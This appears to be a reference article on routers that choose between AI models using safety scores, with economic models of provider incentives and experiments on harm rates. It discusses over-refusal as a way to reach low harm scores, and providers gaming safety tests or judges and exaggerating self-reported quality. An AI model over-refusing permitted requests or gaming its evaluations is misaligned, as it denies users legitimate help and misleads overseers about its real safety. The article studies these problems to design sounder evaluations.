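# Safety-weighted routing between AI models and the incentives it creates for providers

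## How routers use safety scores to choose a model

A router is software that chooses which of several AI models answers a request. The models are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, and they differ widely in price, speed, ability and how readily they produce something harmful. Businesses use routers mainly to save money by sending easy requests to cheap models, while still sending hard requests to models that can answer them well. Some routers also do safety-weighted routing, which means they consider how safe each model is or check whether the company running it meets conditions such as not storing data.

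Companies that sell model answers generally charge by volume, so if a router favours models with good safety ratings, a better rating brings in more revenue. A company can improve its rating by making its model safer, but it can also look for ways to raise the rating without making the model any safer. How strongly a router encourages either approach depends on the rule it uses to choose a model.

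### Routers, cascades and fallbacks

The simplest router looks at the request and makes one choice of model before any model starts to answer. A cascade is a router that tries one model first, usually a small and cheap one, and passes the request to a larger model if the answer fails a check. In *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, a survey of the field, Moslem and Kelleher (2026) describe checks that use the model's confidence, the probabilities it assigned to its words, or a separate program that verifies the answer. They note that working systems often combine the two designs.

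A cascade can cost more than it seems to, because the buyer pays for every model that the request passes through. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) counts this cost in full. But a cascade is better placed to catch harmful responses because it can inspect what the model wrote, while a router that commits in advance has to guess from the request alone.

Either design needs a fallback, the model that takes a request when the first choice is blocked or unavailable. OpenRouter, a large marketplace where developers reach many companies' models through one connection, turns on backup providers by default, but buyers can switch them off. Fallbacks determine who gains when a safety rule blocks the first choice, because the company whose model answers instead gets paid for the request.

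### Who takes part

Developers train models, and hosts run them and sell the answers. A host may run its own models or somebody else's. An open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can have many hosts, so a router may have to choose both a model and a host. "Provider" covers both developers and hosts when their models compete for routed traffic.

The router's operator writes the routing rule. Scorers supply the safety scores it uses. They include academic groups, testing firms and cloud companies such as Microsoft, which ranks the models in its catalogue by safety. Buyers send and pay for the requests, and can often adjust the rule. One company may fill several of these roles, and an operator that also develops models has an obvious interest in routing requests to its own.

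Routing has quickly become a large business. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter. In its announcement of the deal, OpenRouter (2026) said that over 10 million developers and companies used it to send more than 10 trillion tokens a day to more than 400 models (tokens are the word fragments companies use to meter language models). It also said that volume had grown at least tenfold every year since its founding in 2023. Neither company disclosed the price, but the press figures collected in SiliconANGLE's *Stripe buys AI model router OpenRouter in reported $7.5B deal* (2026) range from above $7 billion to above $8 billion. Stripe announced in November that it had completed the purchase, according to Stripe Japan's *Stripe、OpenRouter の買収を完了* (2026).

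Most of this traffic may have nothing to do with safety scores. Stripe listed task complexity, price, speed and reliability as the factors OpenRouter routes on. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the default rule for choosing among hosts balances price against throughput, latency and reliability. Buyers can add their own preferences, and Mills (2026), in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs*, mentions one that is close to safety: which models or providers a company trusts with its data. The size of the business therefore shows how much traffic a safety rule could move if operators adopted one, but not how much such rules move today.

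### What a safety score counts

A safety score is meant to measure how rarely a model produces harmful output. It is usually based on the attack success rate, which is the share of adversarial test prompts, written to coax a model into misbehaving, that draw a harmful answer. A scorer runs a fixed set of prompts through the model and has a judge, either a person or, more often, another model, grade the answers. If 80 of 400 answers are harmful, the attack success rate is 0.20.

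A model's safety score depends partly on how the judges' verdicts are combined. In *False Floors*, Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) use published results from the public benchmark HELM Safety, in which two judge models graded 44 models on 393 harmful behaviours. They count an answer as harmful if either judge flagged it. If they had required both judges to flag it, no model's harm rate could have gone up and some would probably have come down, even though the models were the same.

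A model can also easily get a very low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as a programmer's question about how to kill a process. Testers measure it with a separate set of prompts that sound dangerous but are not. The XSTest collection, for instance, has 250 safe prompts alongside 200 unsafe ones. Bhatti and Vaddina found that, of the 44 models, the one with the lowest harm rate refused harmless requests at 1.62 times the median rate. This is one model in one pool, so it does not prove that safe models are generally overcautious, but it shows that a router can end up favoring an overcautious model if harm is its only safety measure. To avoid this, an operator can count each needless refusal as a failed answer when measuring quality, or penalize refusals separately.

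### Safety as one term in a sum

Most routers already work by adding and subtracting. In the standard rule, as Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *MultiTurnRoute*, write it, the router estimates the quality and the cost of each model's answer, multiplies cost by a weight that the buyer chooses, subtracts, and picks the highest total. Turning the weight up is mathematically the same as tightening a budget. Safety can enter as one more subtraction:

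U = q − λc − wh

Here q is the expected quality of the answer, c is its cost, and h is the model's harm rate. The weights λ and w set how much cost and harm count against quality. The router sends the request to the model with the largest U.

*RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) gives a reason to subtract cost and harm from quality rather than divide quality by them. Suppose a correct answer is worth $1, one system answers 20% of requests correctly at one cent per request, and another answers 90% correctly at ten cents. Dividing gives scores of 20 and 9, so the much less accurate system ranks first. Subtracting gives 19 cents and 80 cents per request, which is the ranking any operator would want.

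Now take two models that cost the same. Model A has q = 0.80 and h = 0.20. Model B is a little worse but much safer, with q = 0.76 and h = 0.05. Ignoring the equal cost term, A scores 0.80 − 0.20w and B scores 0.76 − 0.05w. B scores higher when 0.15w is greater than 0.04, which means w must exceed about 0.27. If B cost more than A, and the difference multiplied by λ were 0.02, w would have to exceed 0.40.

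A safety weight of 0.27 may put more emphasis on safety than it appears to, because its effect depends on which requests h is measured over. Attack success rates come from prompts written to cause trouble, which are rare in ordinary traffic. Suppose that 3% of real requests are risky and the rest never lead to harm. A's harm rate over all traffic is then 0.006 and B's is 0.0015. The gap shrinks from 0.15 to 0.0045, so w must exceed about 8.9 before B wins. This means the operator has to regard one harmful answer as nearly nine times as bad as one failed ordinary answer. Many operators would, but an operator who puts a test score straight into the formula makes that judgement without noticing.

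For providers, the main feature of the sum is that an improvement in one term can substitute for an improvement in another. At w = 0.30, with h again the test score, B leads by 0.745 to 0.740. A's developer can win the traffic back by cutting the harm rate from 0.20 to below about 0.18, raising quality by slightly more than half a percentage point, or making a small price cut. The rule rewards safety at every level but requires no minimum. In this example the traffic moves all at once, but a router that estimates q and h afresh for each request will send some requests to A and some to B, and a change in either model will shift the split.

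*Dynamic LLM Routing and Selection based on User Preferences* (Piskala, Raajaa and colleagues, 2025) describes OptiRoute, an early design for a router that lets users set the weights. Users rate from 0 to 1 how much they care about accuracy, speed, cost, helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The software keeps a register of models with their test results, all converted to a common scale from 0 to 1. It finds the models closest to the request and the user's preferences, drops any that do not suit the type of task or the subject, and scores the rest with the user's weights. If no model suits, it uses a general-purpose one.

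Two details of OptiRoute matter for incentives. Its designers expect that the average user will not understand all the settings, so they offer ready-made profiles with names like "cost-effective" and "ethically-aligned". Whoever writes the profiles then sets the safety weight for most of the traffic. The common scale also affects which model is chosen, though less visibly. If it runs from the worst model in the register to the best, and A and B are the only two in it, then A scores 1 on both quality and harm while B scores 0 on both. With a weight of 0.30, the router would pick B on the raw numbers but A on this scale. A provider's traffic could therefore change because a rival had joined the register.

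### Thresholds and compliance filters

Some operators do not want to trade harm against quality at all. They can use a safety threshold, a minimum standard that a model must meet to receive any traffic. With a ceiling of h = 0.10, model A is excluded, and would be even if its quality were 0.99. The router then chooses among the remaining models based on quality and cost.

Abbas and colleagues use both methods, choosing between them according to whether a harm has a monetary cost. A mistaken refund does, so its probability times its cost is added to the other expenses. In their view, a severe clinical error does not, and adding a severity grade to an amount of money would give a number with no meaningful unit. They instead set a fixed upper limit on the probability of such harms, and the router compares value only among the systems that stay within it. The argument is good for extreme cases.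 For the many cases in between, an operator still has to weigh harm against usefulness when choosing the limit, though only once and in advance.

A compliance filter works the same way, except that it admits only providers that meet a stated condition, typically about how they handle data. OpenRouter lets buyers exclude providers that may store data, or restrict a request to providers with zero data retention, which keep nothing after answering. It also lets organisations restrict their members to approved models or providers.

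Safety and compliance are different criteria, though they are easily confused. A safety score is an estimate, based on testing, of what a model tends to write, while a compliance condition is usually a yes-or-no requirement on the host's conduct. Two hosts running the same open-weight model may therefore have the same attack success rate even though only one passes the compliance filter. A host that stores no data can still serve a model that will explain how to make a weapon.

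Zero data retention can conflict with monitoring for misuse. Under the terms for some of its models, Google keeps no prompts by default but may keep those flagged by its safety classifiers for up to 90 days to look for abuse. OpenRouter tells customers that this fails a strict zero-retention requirement. When customers enforce zero retention on Google's models and leave the other settings at their defaults, OpenRouter excludes these services for enterprise accounts and allows them for others. A strict filter therefore excludes a host because it monitors for misuse. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI explains that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, while existing safety systems compatible with zero retention examine each interaction separately. The company was previewing a method intended to detect such risks while preserving zero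 retention.

### Diverting only the risky requests

The third approach puts a classifier in front of the models. It estimates whether each request is risky and diverts only the ones it flags, either to a safer model or to a refusal. Since most requests are harmless, an operator may not want to give up quality on all of them. Anthropic and OpenAI both divert some risky requests this way among their own models.

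Model B gains much less from this. If the classifier flags 3% of requests, B receives that 3% because of its safety, and A keeps the other 97% because of its quality. B's share also depends on a setting that its developer does not control. If the operator makes the classifier sensitive enough to flag 6% of requests, B's traffic doubles even though B is no safer than before.

A classifier need not make an all-or-nothing decision. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Quality in Large Language Model Routing*, built a router that uses the classifier's output to set the safety weight separately for each request. The classifier gives a probability w that the request is "security-sensitive", meaning that a good response would refuse it or resist malicious instructions hidden in it. The router then scores every model as

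(1 − w) × utility + w × security

and trades the result off against cost. For a request about a recipe, w is close to 0 and only usefulness counts. For a request about breaking into a network it is close to 1, and usefulness hardly matters. Most real requests should fall near one end or the other, so in practice the blend behaves much like a diversion.

The design makes sense only if the most useful models are not also the safest. This was often the case among the 12 open-weight models that Zhang and colleagues tested. Foundation-Sec-8B ranked first in security but ninth in utility, while Qwen3.5-27B ranked fourth in utility and ninth in security. A model like Foundation-Sec-8B would get little traffic on usefulness alone, but a router that also weighs safety would choose it for some requests.

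They also found that a model's safety depends on how long an answer the router allows. Qwen3-Coder-30B had its best security results with a limit of 120 tokens, but its utility was 40.5% at that limit, compared with 79.4% at about 4,000 tokens. So a router can sometimes get safer behaviour by shortening the answer instead of changing the model, which may protect the buyer better but sends no additional requests to safer competitors.

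The three rules therefore reward different things, as models A and B show if A's developer gradually brings its harm rate down. Suppose that B stays at 0.05, costs remain equal, and flagged requests go to whichever model has the lower harm rate. A's share of the traffic would be:

| A's harm rate | Weighted sum, w = 0.30 | Ceiling of 0.10 | Classifier flagging 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0% | 0% | 97% |
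| 0.12 | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 0.09 | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 0.04 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Under the weighted sum, A's developer gets the entire gain from the first modest improvement, and later ones only protect that gain against rivals. Under the ceiling, the developer gains nothing by lowering A's score from 0.20 to 0.12, gets the full benefit once the score falls below 0.10, and has no reason to lower it further. With the classifier, the developer gains nothing until A is safer than B, and then gains 3%.

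## Economic models of providers competing for routed traffic

A routing rule sets the reward for a better safety score, and providers choose how to earn it. Economists model such choices by specifying what each party wants and can do, then working out what it would choose. Few of these models deal with safety-weighted routing itself. The closest ones cover leaderboards, regulation and the pricing of AI services, and they often treat safety as one quality among several or leave it out.

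### The case for routing as a force for safety

*Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest argument that routing should make models safer. It first describes the market without routers, where most people use one general-purpose model for everything because learning another interface and paying for another subscription is a nuisance. A developer can keep these users with a model that is good enough at most things. The developer has little commercial reason to do safety research that would delay a release, and some reason to test for risks too lightly and report too few of them.

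A router saves users the trouble of switching models, because it can send the next request to a different one automatically. In the system that Quirke and colleagues propose, independent judges grade every model on qualities such as factual accuracy, legality and bias. Users choose which of these matter for a request, and the router picks a model accordingly. A developer that neglected one quality would lose the requests where it mattered to users. A small company could win those requests with a model that did one thing well.

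Router operators have a reason to test models honestly, because a router that relies on bad scores sends requests to the wrong models and disappoints its customers. Quirke and colleagues also expect operators to publish objective rankings, so developers would know what to improve.

Six of the ten authors are affiliated with Martian, a company that sells routing. Their position paper has no data on whether developers respond to routers in this way, but it lists several objections to its argument. A few companies might come to dominate specialist models or routing itself. Some developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have a legal form that lets them weigh the public benefit alongside profit, so a purely profit-based account may not describe them accurately. Using several models can add delay and cost. General-purpose models may also be good enough for most people, though the authors reply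 that specialists do better where mistakes have serious consequences.

The argument also depends on two assumptions that the list omits: that operators will pay for honest rankings, and that developers can rank higher only by making safer models.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, give a reason to doubt that operators will spend enough on testing. Good tests are expensive, and once the results are public, regulators, buyers and competitors can use them for free. In their model, a test's producer captures only a fraction of its value to society, and so spends less on keeping it accurate than would be best for society. Unlike other test producers, an operator can use accurate scores to route better than its competitors. This gives it a reason to test carefully, but it would lose the advantage by publishing the scores, so it may keep them to itself.

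Operators can also have interests that conflict with their customers'. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) models a company that owns the router, a cheap standard model and a slower, more expensive reasoning model. Customers pay a flat subscription, so each request costs the company money, and it weighs that cost against the risk that a frustrated customer will cancel. The company's best route can therefore differ from the one the customer would prefer. If few customers are likely to cancel, the company may gain by slowing its models down so that people use them less. A marketplace that took a share of customers' spending would have no reason to discourage use, though it might favour expensive models.

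### Real work and score-only work

The simple economic model below illustrates what happens when developers can raise a score without making an AI model safer. It is original to this reference.

A provider can do real safety work, x, which makes its model safer and raises its safety score by the same amount. It can also do score-only work, y, such as training the model on questions that closely resemble the test. Each unit of that raises the score by g and leaves the model as harmful as before, so g says how cheaply the provider can game the score. The provider chooses x and y to maximise

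Vw(x + gy) − x²/2 − y²/2

Here V is the value of the traffic at stake and w is the safety weight, so each point of score earns Vw. The squared terms are costs, so each unit of work costs more than the last.

After x units of real work, one more unit costs the provider x and earns it Vw, so it stops at x = Vw. After y units of score-only work, one more unit costs y and earns gVw, so it stops at y = gVw. Together, the two kinds of work raise its score by x + gy = Vw(1 + g²).

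Suppose Vw = 1. A provider with g = 0.5 does 1 unit of real work and 0.5 units of score-only work, and its score rises by 1.25. A provider with g = 2 does 1 unit of real work and 2 units of score-only work, and its score rises by 5. Real safety improves by 1 in both cases, but anyone looking at the scores would think the second provider had improved four times as much. A rival that had done 3 units of real work and no gaming would rank below the second provider.

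In this example, gaming misleads the router but doesn't reduce real safety work, and doubling the safety weight would still double that work. This is because real work and gaming have separate costs, as if the provider could always hire a second team. If the provider instead has a fixed budget, so that x + y = B, and there are no squared costs, the score gain is B + (g − 1)y. When g is greater than 1, the gain rises with y, so the provider spends its entire budget on gaming, however heavily the router weighs safety. When g is less than 1, it spends everything on real work.

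Most providers would do some safety work even if routing did not depend on their safety scores, whether from conviction or from fear of lawsuits. Suppose these other motives make each unit of real work worth an additional r to the provider. A unit of budget then brings in Vw + r if spent on real work and gVw if spent on gaming, so the provider switches to gaming when (g − 1)Vw exceeds r. With g = 2 and r = 0.5, this happens once Vw passes 0.5. Below that point the whole budget goes to real safety work, as it would without the router, and above it none does. A router that weights the safety score heavily could therefore leave models less safe than one that gives it no weight.

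The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in a 1991 paper on jobs with several tasks. For example, teachers who are paid according to their pupils' test results have a reason to drill pupils for the test and spend less time on things it cannot measure, such as curiosity. If both compete for the same hours, the school may do better to pay a fixed salary. A developer probably faces a weaker form of this trade-off, because it can hire more people. But experienced safety researchers and computing power are scarce, so work on a test still takes some of them away from other work.

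### Making the score harder to game

An operator can affect g through its choice of tests. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018) considers an evaluator who sees only certain measurable features of a person and wants to reward self-improvement rather than gaming. It works out when a scoring rule can induce a chosen kind of effort. The setting has one person facing one evaluator, and allows any rule under which doing better on a feature never lowers the score. According to the summary in *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022), a weighted sum can produce any pattern of effort that such a rule can. Most routers already use a weighted sum, so an operator worried about gaming would gain more from better tests and weights than from a more complex formula.

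For example, suppose a provider can game a public test at g = 2 but a private test, whose questions it has never seen, at only g = 0.5. If the public test makes up a share a of the safety score, the combined g is 0.5 + 1.5a, which is below 1 as long as a is less than one third. A provider with a fixed budget would then spend it on real safety work, though it would have spent it all on gaming if the public test were the only one.

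Private tests do not always help, however. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market of model companies, testers and customers, with language models playing the strategic parties. Safety was one of six abilities on which models differed. Switching from public to private tests narrowed the gap between test scores and customer satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few, depending on which abilities the private questions gave credit for. Customer satisfaction is also an imperfect measure of safety, since some customers will be satisfied by an answer that a safer model would have refused to give.

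In Esposito and Zhang's model, publishing a test's questions makes gaming easier and shortens the time the test stays useful. Publishing the testing methods, the examiners' credentials and the checks for leaked questions makes the tester more accountable, which keeps the test useful for longer. An operator can therefore be open about how it scores models without releasing the questions.

In their model, a company can also try to influence the test so that it gives more weight to what the company's models already do well. The x and y of the illustration leave this option out. The company can do this without changing any published weights, by persuading the tester to include one kind of harm and leave out another. The more money depends on the score, the more this influence is worth, so a large safety weight would lead to more lobbying over what counts as safe, as well as more work on the models.

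### How much the traffic is worth

The illustration gives every provider the same reward, Vw, for a point of score, but in practice a point is worth more to some providers than to others. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) models developers who divide their investment among several abilities. Each developer wants to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible, and the evaluator decides how much each ability counts.

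The value of improving an ability is its weight multiplied by the slope of the curve that converts a lead into a chance of winning. This curve is usually the logistic, an S-shaped curve whose slope is 0.25 when two providers are level, about 0.10 when they are 2 units apart and under 0.02 when they are 4 units apart. The same safety weight would therefore give a provider that was level with its rival about 14 times as much incentive to improve safety as one that was 4 units ahead or behind.

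Raman and colleagues found that the gap between the leading model and the tenth on LM Arena, a leaderboard built from people's votes between pairs of answers, shrank by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. With models this close, a small difference in safety could change a router's choice. But the eight categories the researchers analysed, which include coding, mathematics and creative writing, do not cover safety, and the researchers do not claim that the leaderboard caused the gap to narrow.

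Even a large safety weight may not get every developer to work on safety. In one of their examples, two abilities count equally, and each of two developers is four times as productive at one ability as at the other. In one equilibrium, each developer invests only in its stronger ability, and neither could do better by changing only its own plans. If the abilities were coding and safety, the coding specialist would do no safety work, even though safety made up half of the score.

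A provider that is well ahead of its rivals can also keep much of the benefit for itself. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows this for the amount of computation a model uses to answer a question. In its example, a provider has a quick mode that is 70% accurate and costs it $0.25, and a slow mode that is 90% accurate and costs it $1. It charges 25% more than its cost. A customer who values each percentage point of accuracy at two cents gains about $1.09 from the quick mode after paying for it, and $0.55 from the slow one. The only rival's best offer would give the customer a gain of about $0.38, so the first provider gets the business with either mode. It chooses the slow mode, which raises its profit from about 6 cents to 25.

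In tests on real models, Artola Velasco and colleagues found that a market like this could be up to 19% inefficient. They did not study safety, but a provider with a comfortable lead in quality or price could similarly save money by letting its harm rate rise. It would lose no traffic as long as its total score stayed above the runner-up's.

It is hard to tell how much weight buyers currently put on safety. *Pricing Online LLM Services with Data-Calibrated Stackelberg Routing Game* (Guo, Bai and Jin, 2025) fits a model of competing providers to traffic data from OpenRouter. In the model, users care about price, delay, congestion and a "perceived value" estimated separately for each service. The model accounts for about 90% of the variation in traffic without any term for safety. Buyers may still care about safety, because a service's reputation for it would be part of its perceived value,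 but a developer could not use these estimates to work out how much traffic a safer model would bring.

### Why a threshold rewards only providers near the line

A safety threshold replaces the reward for each point with a single reward for reaching the threshold. In the same illustration, again with separate costs for the two kinds of work, suppose that a provider's score is T points below the threshold, and that it receives traffic worth V if it reaches the threshold and nothing otherwise. The cheapest way to reach it still involves g units of score-only work for each unit of real work. The provider therefore does T/(1 + g²) units of real work, at a total cost of T²/(2(1 + g²)), and makes the effort only if that cost is less than V.

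With V = 1, the amount of real safety work is:

| Points below the line | Real work when g = 0.5 | Real work when g = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (already over) | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

Providers already above the safety threshold gain nothing by improving further, and those far below it find reaching it too expensive. Only providers slightly below the threshold try to raise their scores. When gaming the safety measure is cheap, providers further below also find it worthwhile to reach the threshold. A provider 3 points below now reaches it, but with only 0.6 points of real improvement and the rest from gaming. The router then treats its model as equal in safety to one that met the threshold honestly.

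In the row for 1.5 points, easier gaming cuts real work from 1.2 to 0.3, because a provider that has reached the threshold by gaming has no reason to do more. Under the weighted sum, easier gaming left the amount of real work unchanged as long as the two kinds of work had separate costs. In practice, providers just over the threshold might keep working for fear of failing the next test, particularly if scores vary between rounds.

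*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion about a regulator that approves any model meeting a minimum standard. Each company spends exactly enough to meet the standard, or stays out if approval is worth less to it than that cost. To get companies to spend more, the regulator would pair approved models at random and give a bonus to the safer one in each pair.

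Companies then have a reason to exceed the minimum. Suppose meeting the standard costs 0.50, on a scale where 1 is the most that approval and the bonus together could be worth to any company. If companies' valuations are spread evenly, a company that values the bonus at 0.20 would spend about 0.555 under Bornstein and colleagues' formula, or 11% more than the minimum. In their simulations, the scheme raised compliance by about 20% and participation by up to 15%, compared with the minimum standard alone. A router could do something similar by admitting only models above a threshold and giving more traffic to the safer of those.

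These economic models assume that a company can raise its compliance score only by spending more to make its model more compliant. If companies could game the score, the bonus would go to whichever company in the pair scored higher, even if its model were no more compliant.

### When providers report their own scores

So far the score has come from somebody's test. Some routers could instead rely on what providers say about themselves, which would let a provider raise its score by lying.

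Prakash (2026), in *The Provenance Paradox in Multi-Agent LLM Routing*, simulated routing among 10 providers with true quality between 0.45 and 0.95. Seven reported their quality almost exactly. The other three exaggerated by 0.35 to 0.45, enough to make their claims the highest in the group. Over 100 tasks, a router that picked the highest claim sent every request to these three and got an average quality of 0.55. Picking at random got 0.68, and a router given each provider's true quality got 0.95.

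The result depends on how many providers lie and by how much. Prakash repeated the simulation in 36 settings, varying the share of dishonest providers, the size of the exaggeration and the number of providers. Trusting the claims was worse than choosing at random in 10 settings, mostly where at least 30% of providers lied and the lies were fairly large. In the others, trusting the claims was better than choosing at random, but never as good as using the true figures. The liars in the main simulation were also poor performers, and trusting the claims would have done less damage if good providers had exaggerated too.

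A small check with real models gave weaker results. Prakash used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, and a second copy of Haiku instructed to answer in one or two sentences. This short-answer copy had the highest claimed quality. On ten reasoning tasks, which Sonnet marked out of 10, the router that relied on claimed scores always chose the short-answer copy and averaged 8.90. Random choice averaged 9.30, as did the router that used verified scores, which always chose Sonnet. Verification therefore avoided the harm from the false claim but did no better than random choice. With only ten tasks and all the models scoring close to the maximum, it had little room to do better.

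These experiments measured answer quality, but false claims about safety could be harder to catch. A buyer may soon notice poor answers, whereas harmful ones are rare in ordinary traffic, so a false safety claim could go undetected for thousands of requests. The "verified" scores in the simulation were also perfectly accurate. A real verifier would run a test that providers could game, and it might depend on those providers for fees. Other industries have tackled the fee problem by assigning auditors at random.

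Another option is to punish providers when customers complain. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) studies marketplaces where AI agents are the sellers and the platform sees only noisy, biased complaints. It points out that a penalty designed for a perfectly rational seller may have no effect on a language model, whose behaviour depends heavily on the wording of its instructions. Complaints are also likely to miss some safety failures, because a person who asked for help with a crime and got it is unlikely to report the model.

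### An auction that makes lying unprofitable

Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, take a different approach. They let providers predict their own performance but arrange the payments so that lying does not pay. It is a reverse auction, in which sellers compete for a buyer's business, and it runs separately for each request:

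1. The buyer states what a satisfactory answer is worth and commits to a judge that will accept or reject the answer.
2. Each provider submits its chance of being accepted and its cost. The buyer multiplies the chance by the value of a satisfactory answer and subtracts the cost, which gives the provider's score.
3. The provider with the highest score answers the request. If no score is above zero, nobody does.
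4. The judge accepts or rejects the answer.
5. If the judge accepts it, the winner receives the full value of a satisfactory answer minus the runner-up's score. If the judge rejects it, the winner receives nothing and still owes the runner-up's score. The losers neither pay nor receive anything.

In one of their simulations, a satisfactory answer is worth 20, which can be read as 20 cents. The best provider has a 95% chance of acceptance and a cost of 13.8 cents, for a score of 5.25 (calculated from unrounded figures). The runner-up has an 88% chance and a cost of 12.8 cents, for a score of 4.81. If the judge accepts the winner's answer, the winner receives 20 − 4.81 = 15.19 cents. If not, it has to pay 4.81 cents, so Chen and colleagues suggest that providers keep a deposit with the buyer. After costs, the winner earns 0.44 cents on average, which equals its lead over the runner-up. The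 buyer keeps the remaining 4.81 cents of the winner's 5.25.

Suppose the runner-up exaggerates and bids a score of 6. It wins, but it has to give up the other provider's score of 5.25, and its real chance of acceptance is still 88%, so it loses 0.44 cents on average. The best provider cannot gain by changing its bid either, because its payment depends on the judge and the runner-up's score, and its bid affects only whether it wins.

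Chen and colleagues prove that bidding honestly is every provider's best strategy, whatever the others bid. The proof covers the overall score, so a provider that overstated its chance and its cost by matching amounts would do neither better nor worse. The proof also assumes that a provider would learn nothing new from the others' bids about how the judge will treat its own answer. If those bids could shift its estimate by up to 5 percentage points, it could gain at most 20 × 0.05 = 1 cent by lying, which is more than twice what the honest winner earns in the example.

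Artola Velasco and colleagues propose a similar auction, in which providers bid a price and an expected quality. They prove that it leaves users at least as well off as the second-best offer would have.

The auction of Chen and colleagues protects the buyer less, because the judge makes mistakes. They show that the buyer will not lose money on average if the judge accepts the winner's answers no more often than they are truly satisfactory, or if the runner-up's score is usually high enough to cover the cost of the judge's errors.

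The auction was also tested on recorded answers from 11 older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. It balanced quality and cost better than five conventional routers on all six sets of tasks, though on one, a test of general knowledge, it beat the best of the five by only 0.785 to 0.783. Small neural networks stood in for the providers and reported their predictions unaltered, so the experiment tested how well the auction used honest bids. The argument that real companies would bid honestly rests on the proof.

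The auction makes providers truthful about whether the judge will accept an answer, but the judge can accept unsafe answers. Suppose the runner-up spends another half a cent per answer making its output look better to the judge. Its chance of acceptance rises to 98%, but the share of its answers that are truly satisfactory stays at 88%. It can now honestly bid a score of 6.3, which wins the request and earns it about 1.05 cents on average. The buyer's average gain falls from 4.81 cents to about 3.25.

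An operator may consider a harmful answer many times worse than a useless one, but the judge in this auction can only accept or reject, so the provider loses the same 20 cents for either. The buyer could add a larger penalty for harm, but this would deter only the kinds of harm the judge could recognise.

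## Experiments on whether safety-aware routers reduce harm

Adding a safety score to a routing rule reduces harm only if the router then delivers safer answers. Otherwise, developers may compete hard for better scores while users see little benefit. Researchers have tested this by giving the same prompts to many models, grading all the answers, and working out which answer each router would have delivered. Because the models don't change, these experiments can show whether routing on safety reduces harm, but not how developers would respond to it.

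### Early work

A router that ignores safety can increase harm by sending harmful requests to a model that answers them. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) tested three open-source routers that had learned from people's votes which requests needed a stronger model. The routers chose between OpenAI's GPT-4o and a weaker model, the small open-weight Mistral-7B. GPT-4o refused every harmful request made in plain words, while Mistral answered them all. Out of 50 harmful requests, the three routers sent only 2, 4 and 24 to GPT-4o. The first router would therefore have produced 48 harmful answers, compared with none if every request had gone to GPT-4o.

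Amazon's commercial router for two Llama models sent 69% of the harmful requests to the larger one, while its router for Anthropic's models sent only 10% to the stronger one. Sending a harmful request to a weaker model matters only if that model is also less safe, as Mistral clearly was.

*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Xue and colleagues cite as their example of safety-aware routing, chooses between two filters that check requests and answers for harm, not between models that answer requests. It sends hard cases to a large filter and the rest to a small one. The large filter handled about a fifth of the cases, and the average F1 score, which balances missed harms against false alarms, rose to 0.755 from 0.672 for the small filter alone. This takes less computation than running the large filter on every case, but it sends no extra traffic to developers whose models give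 safer answers.

### The best fixed model as a baseline

The simplest alternative to a safety router is to send every request to the safest model. If a router cannot beat using that model alone, its operator has no reason to choose a model separately for each request.

*LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared the answer quality of routing methods on 21 datasets with 33 models. Most methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including widely used commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

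Bhatti and Vaddina argue that whether routers avoid harm better than a fixed model depends on how the researcher picks that model. *LLMRouterBench* picks it with hindsight, as the model that did best on the test data. An operator has to pick a model from past results, without knowing how well it will do on future requests.

Choosing the fixed model after seeing the test results makes it look safer than it is. Suppose models A and B both give harmful answers to 10% of requests in the long run, but on one test A happens to score 8% and B 12%. A researcher who then picks A as the fixed model will report a rate of 8%, although an operator choosing in advance should have expected 10% from either. With 44 models instead of two, the luckiest one may score far below its true rate. Bhatti and Vaddina call such a score a "false floor" because an operator could have reached it only by luck.

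In LLMRouterBench's setting, picking a model with hindsight made no difference, because the same model was picked either way. Hindsight matters more when the test requests differ from the earlier ones, since the model that was safest before may no longer be the safest.

### Testing routers on new kinds of harm

Bhatti and Vaddina ran their main test on HELM Safety's 393 harmful behaviours, which fall into seven categories, including copyright. They divided the categories into five groups and hid one group at a time. They trained the router and picked the fixed model on the other four groups, then tested both on the hidden group, so the router faced kinds of harm it had not seen in training. They did this with all 44 models, and with 200 randomly drawn pools of two models, 200 of three and 200 of five.

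For each model, their router estimates from the words of a request how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. It then blends this estimate with the model's average:

score = λ × (predicted harm on this request) + (1 − λ) × (average predicted harm)

The router sends each request to the model with the lowest score. Suppose model A has a predicted harm of 0.05 on a request and 0.20 on average, while model B has 0.10 on the request and 0.08 on average. With λ = 1, only the prediction for that request counts, so A gets it. With λ = 0.2, A scores 0.17 and B about 0.08, so B gets it. With λ = 0, the router ignores the request and always chooses the model with the lowest average. The researchers set λ to the value that worked best in training.

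The harm rates on the hidden categories were:

| Models in the pool | Best fixed model, picked with hindsight | Best fixed model, picked in training | Router |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.187 | 0.230 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.181 |
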